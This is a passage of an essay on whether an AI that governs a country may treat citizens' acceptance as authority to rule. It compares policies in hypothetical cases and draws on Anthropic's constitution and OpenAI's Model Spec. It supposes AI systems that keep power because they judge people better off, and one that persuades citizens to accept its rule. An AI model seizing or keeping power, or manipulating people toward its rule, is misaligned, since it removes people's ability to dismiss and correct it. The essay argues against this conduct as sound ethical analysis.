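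The biggest problem with the trial is that if most people say no at the end and the system takes over for good, they can't change their minds again. The remedy is to let them keep the power to dismiss the system whatever they answer. Then it is no longer a trial, and Lena has the same power to dismiss it that Marta has.

One policy is for the AI to count acceptance as evidence of welfare but never as authority to rule. It would take Lena's contentment as a sign that she lives well, but a weaker sign where its own influence may have shaped her answer. To have the right to govern, it would need something like Marta's referendum, which people could have decided the other way and can repeat. This policy removes much of the AI's incentive to produce acceptance, because acceptance no longer prolongs its rule. Some incentive remains, because contentment would still raise the AI's welfare score.

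Under this policy, the system in Lena's country has no authority to govern, but patients may die if it stops suddenly. So the designers would have to add a duty to restore people's power to dismiss it. They would also have to make authority a limit on what the system may do, because an AI that aims only at welfare will keep ruling whenever it calculates that people are better off that way. Even a utilitarian has a good reason to accept this limit, since the AI's estimate of welfare is least reliable where it has influenced people the most, and nobody can correct the error if it keeps power.

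| Policy | Marta, who voted for the system and can dismiss it | Lena, born under a system that nobody can dismiss | Pavel, whom the AI persuaded and who can't dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take acceptance at face value | The system stays, and voters can correct a mistake | The system stays for good | The system stays, and its persuasion has paid off |
| Keep the earlier weights | The system stays, because she wanted it when she voted | She has no earlier weight | Control returns, however good the arguments were |
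| Discount acceptance that the AI produced | The system stays, unless it swayed the vote | It depends on whether growing up under the system counts as its influence | Control returns if the conversations made the difference |
| Restore control and ask again | She already has control | She can compare both arrangements | He can reconsider, if the system stays out of the debate |
| Treat acceptance as evidence, never authority | The system stays because of the vote, not her contentment | She may be living well, but the system has no right to rule her | His answer is weak evidence and gives no right to rule |

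The choice of policy matters least in Marta's country, because her fellow citizens can undo whatever the AI gets wrong. In the other two countries, the last policy seems best, provided that the AI must also give people back the power to dismiss it. This policy doesn't require the AI to guess what Lena would have wanted in a different life, or Lena to prove that she is really happy. Discounting acceptance that the AI produced is still useful for measuring welfare, but it is too uncertain to settle who should rule.

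### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed descriptions of how they want their models to behave, Anthropic in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Neither company wrote for a model that already governs a country, so applying their wording to Lena takes some inference.

Anthropic writes in its summary of the constitution that it wants Claude to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". For decisions about a person's own life, this is close to taking their word at face value. The full text, published in January 2026, adds that relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Lena could easily meet this condition, since she may have thought hard about the system and still be glad to rely on it.

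But Anthropic doesn't rely only on users' endorsement. Current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, so it asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, and to put this above its other ethical judgements if they conflict. On this reasoning, a model that sincerely concluded that Marta was better off under its rule would still have to leave people able to stop it, however content she was.

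It matters who those people are. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) explains that this kind of safety means, in particular, not undermining Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut a model down or retrain it. He helped write the constitution but speaks only for himself. A company could have complete control over the system in Lena's country while Lena has none. Anthropic also ties its priority on safety to the current period of AI development, so that priority may not last.

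The constitution's passages on concentrated power are more relevant to Lena. Anthropic compares Claude's refusal to help someone seize power illegitimately to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. In the January text, legitimacy depends partly on whether someone gained power through a fair process and whether people can later contest or undo it. Lena's contentment affects neither. This wording supports distinguishing people's acceptance of power from the authority to hold it.

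OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the Spec has been reorganised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A system that kept Lena happy but unable to change anything would fall short of that value.

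An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more explicit. In it, the company writes that "humanity should be in control of how AI is used" and commits itself not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. This commitment makes no exception for people who have stopped minding the loss of control. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared this version with the newer one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

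OpenAI also doesn't want its models to pursue human welfare on their own initiative. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, and argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This resembles the objection that discounting is itself rule by AI. It counts against a model that seizes power for Lena's sake, and also against one that restores her elections without instructions. The decision then belongs to whoever instructs the model, and that might be a government that had abolished elections, although OpenAI says it doesn't want control of AI to be in the hands of a few.

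Some of OpenAI's 2025 rules for models that carry out long tasks would also suit a government. OpenAI requires the model and the user to agree on what the model may do, and the model must not go further even if that seems to be in the user's best interest. It should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Each agreement must also include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new one. OpenAI had jobs such as booking a business trip in mind, but if we applied the timer to a country, an AI's mandate would lapse after, say, four years unless citizens renewed it. That comes close to restoring control and asking again, except that the AI has to keep asking. OpenAI also warns that too many requests for confirmation could get users into the habit of approving everything, and a country that held a referendum every month might have the same problem.

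In Pavel's case, the 2025 rules would be preventive. A model must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, so the system shouldn't have campaigned for its own rule. It shouldn't avoid the subject either, because OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as also pursuing an agenda, one that favours the status quo. If two of the Spec's most basic rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, but it isn't clear whether inaction for a system that governs a country means continuing to govern or stopping.

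Both companies' wording therefore best supports treating acceptance as evidence but never as authority. OpenAI's timer and its preference for reversible actions also somewhat support restoring control. On users' own decisions, both companies lean towards taking people at their word, and OpenAI lets a model push back politely but has it respect the user's final decision. Nothing in the wording favours keeping the weights that people held before a change. Neither company offers a way to discount acceptance that an AI has produced, though both want to stop their models from manipulating people.

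These documents would give Lena only limited protection. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that the constitution doesn't govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. Anthropic did refuse the department's demand in February 2026 for unrestricted access for all lawful purposes, but that was the company's own decision about a contract. A model built to govern a country would probably count as specialised too. Companies can also rewrite their rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October revision was a fifth. Lena could comment on the Spec, as OpenAI invites the public to do, but she couldn't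 vote on what the company decided.
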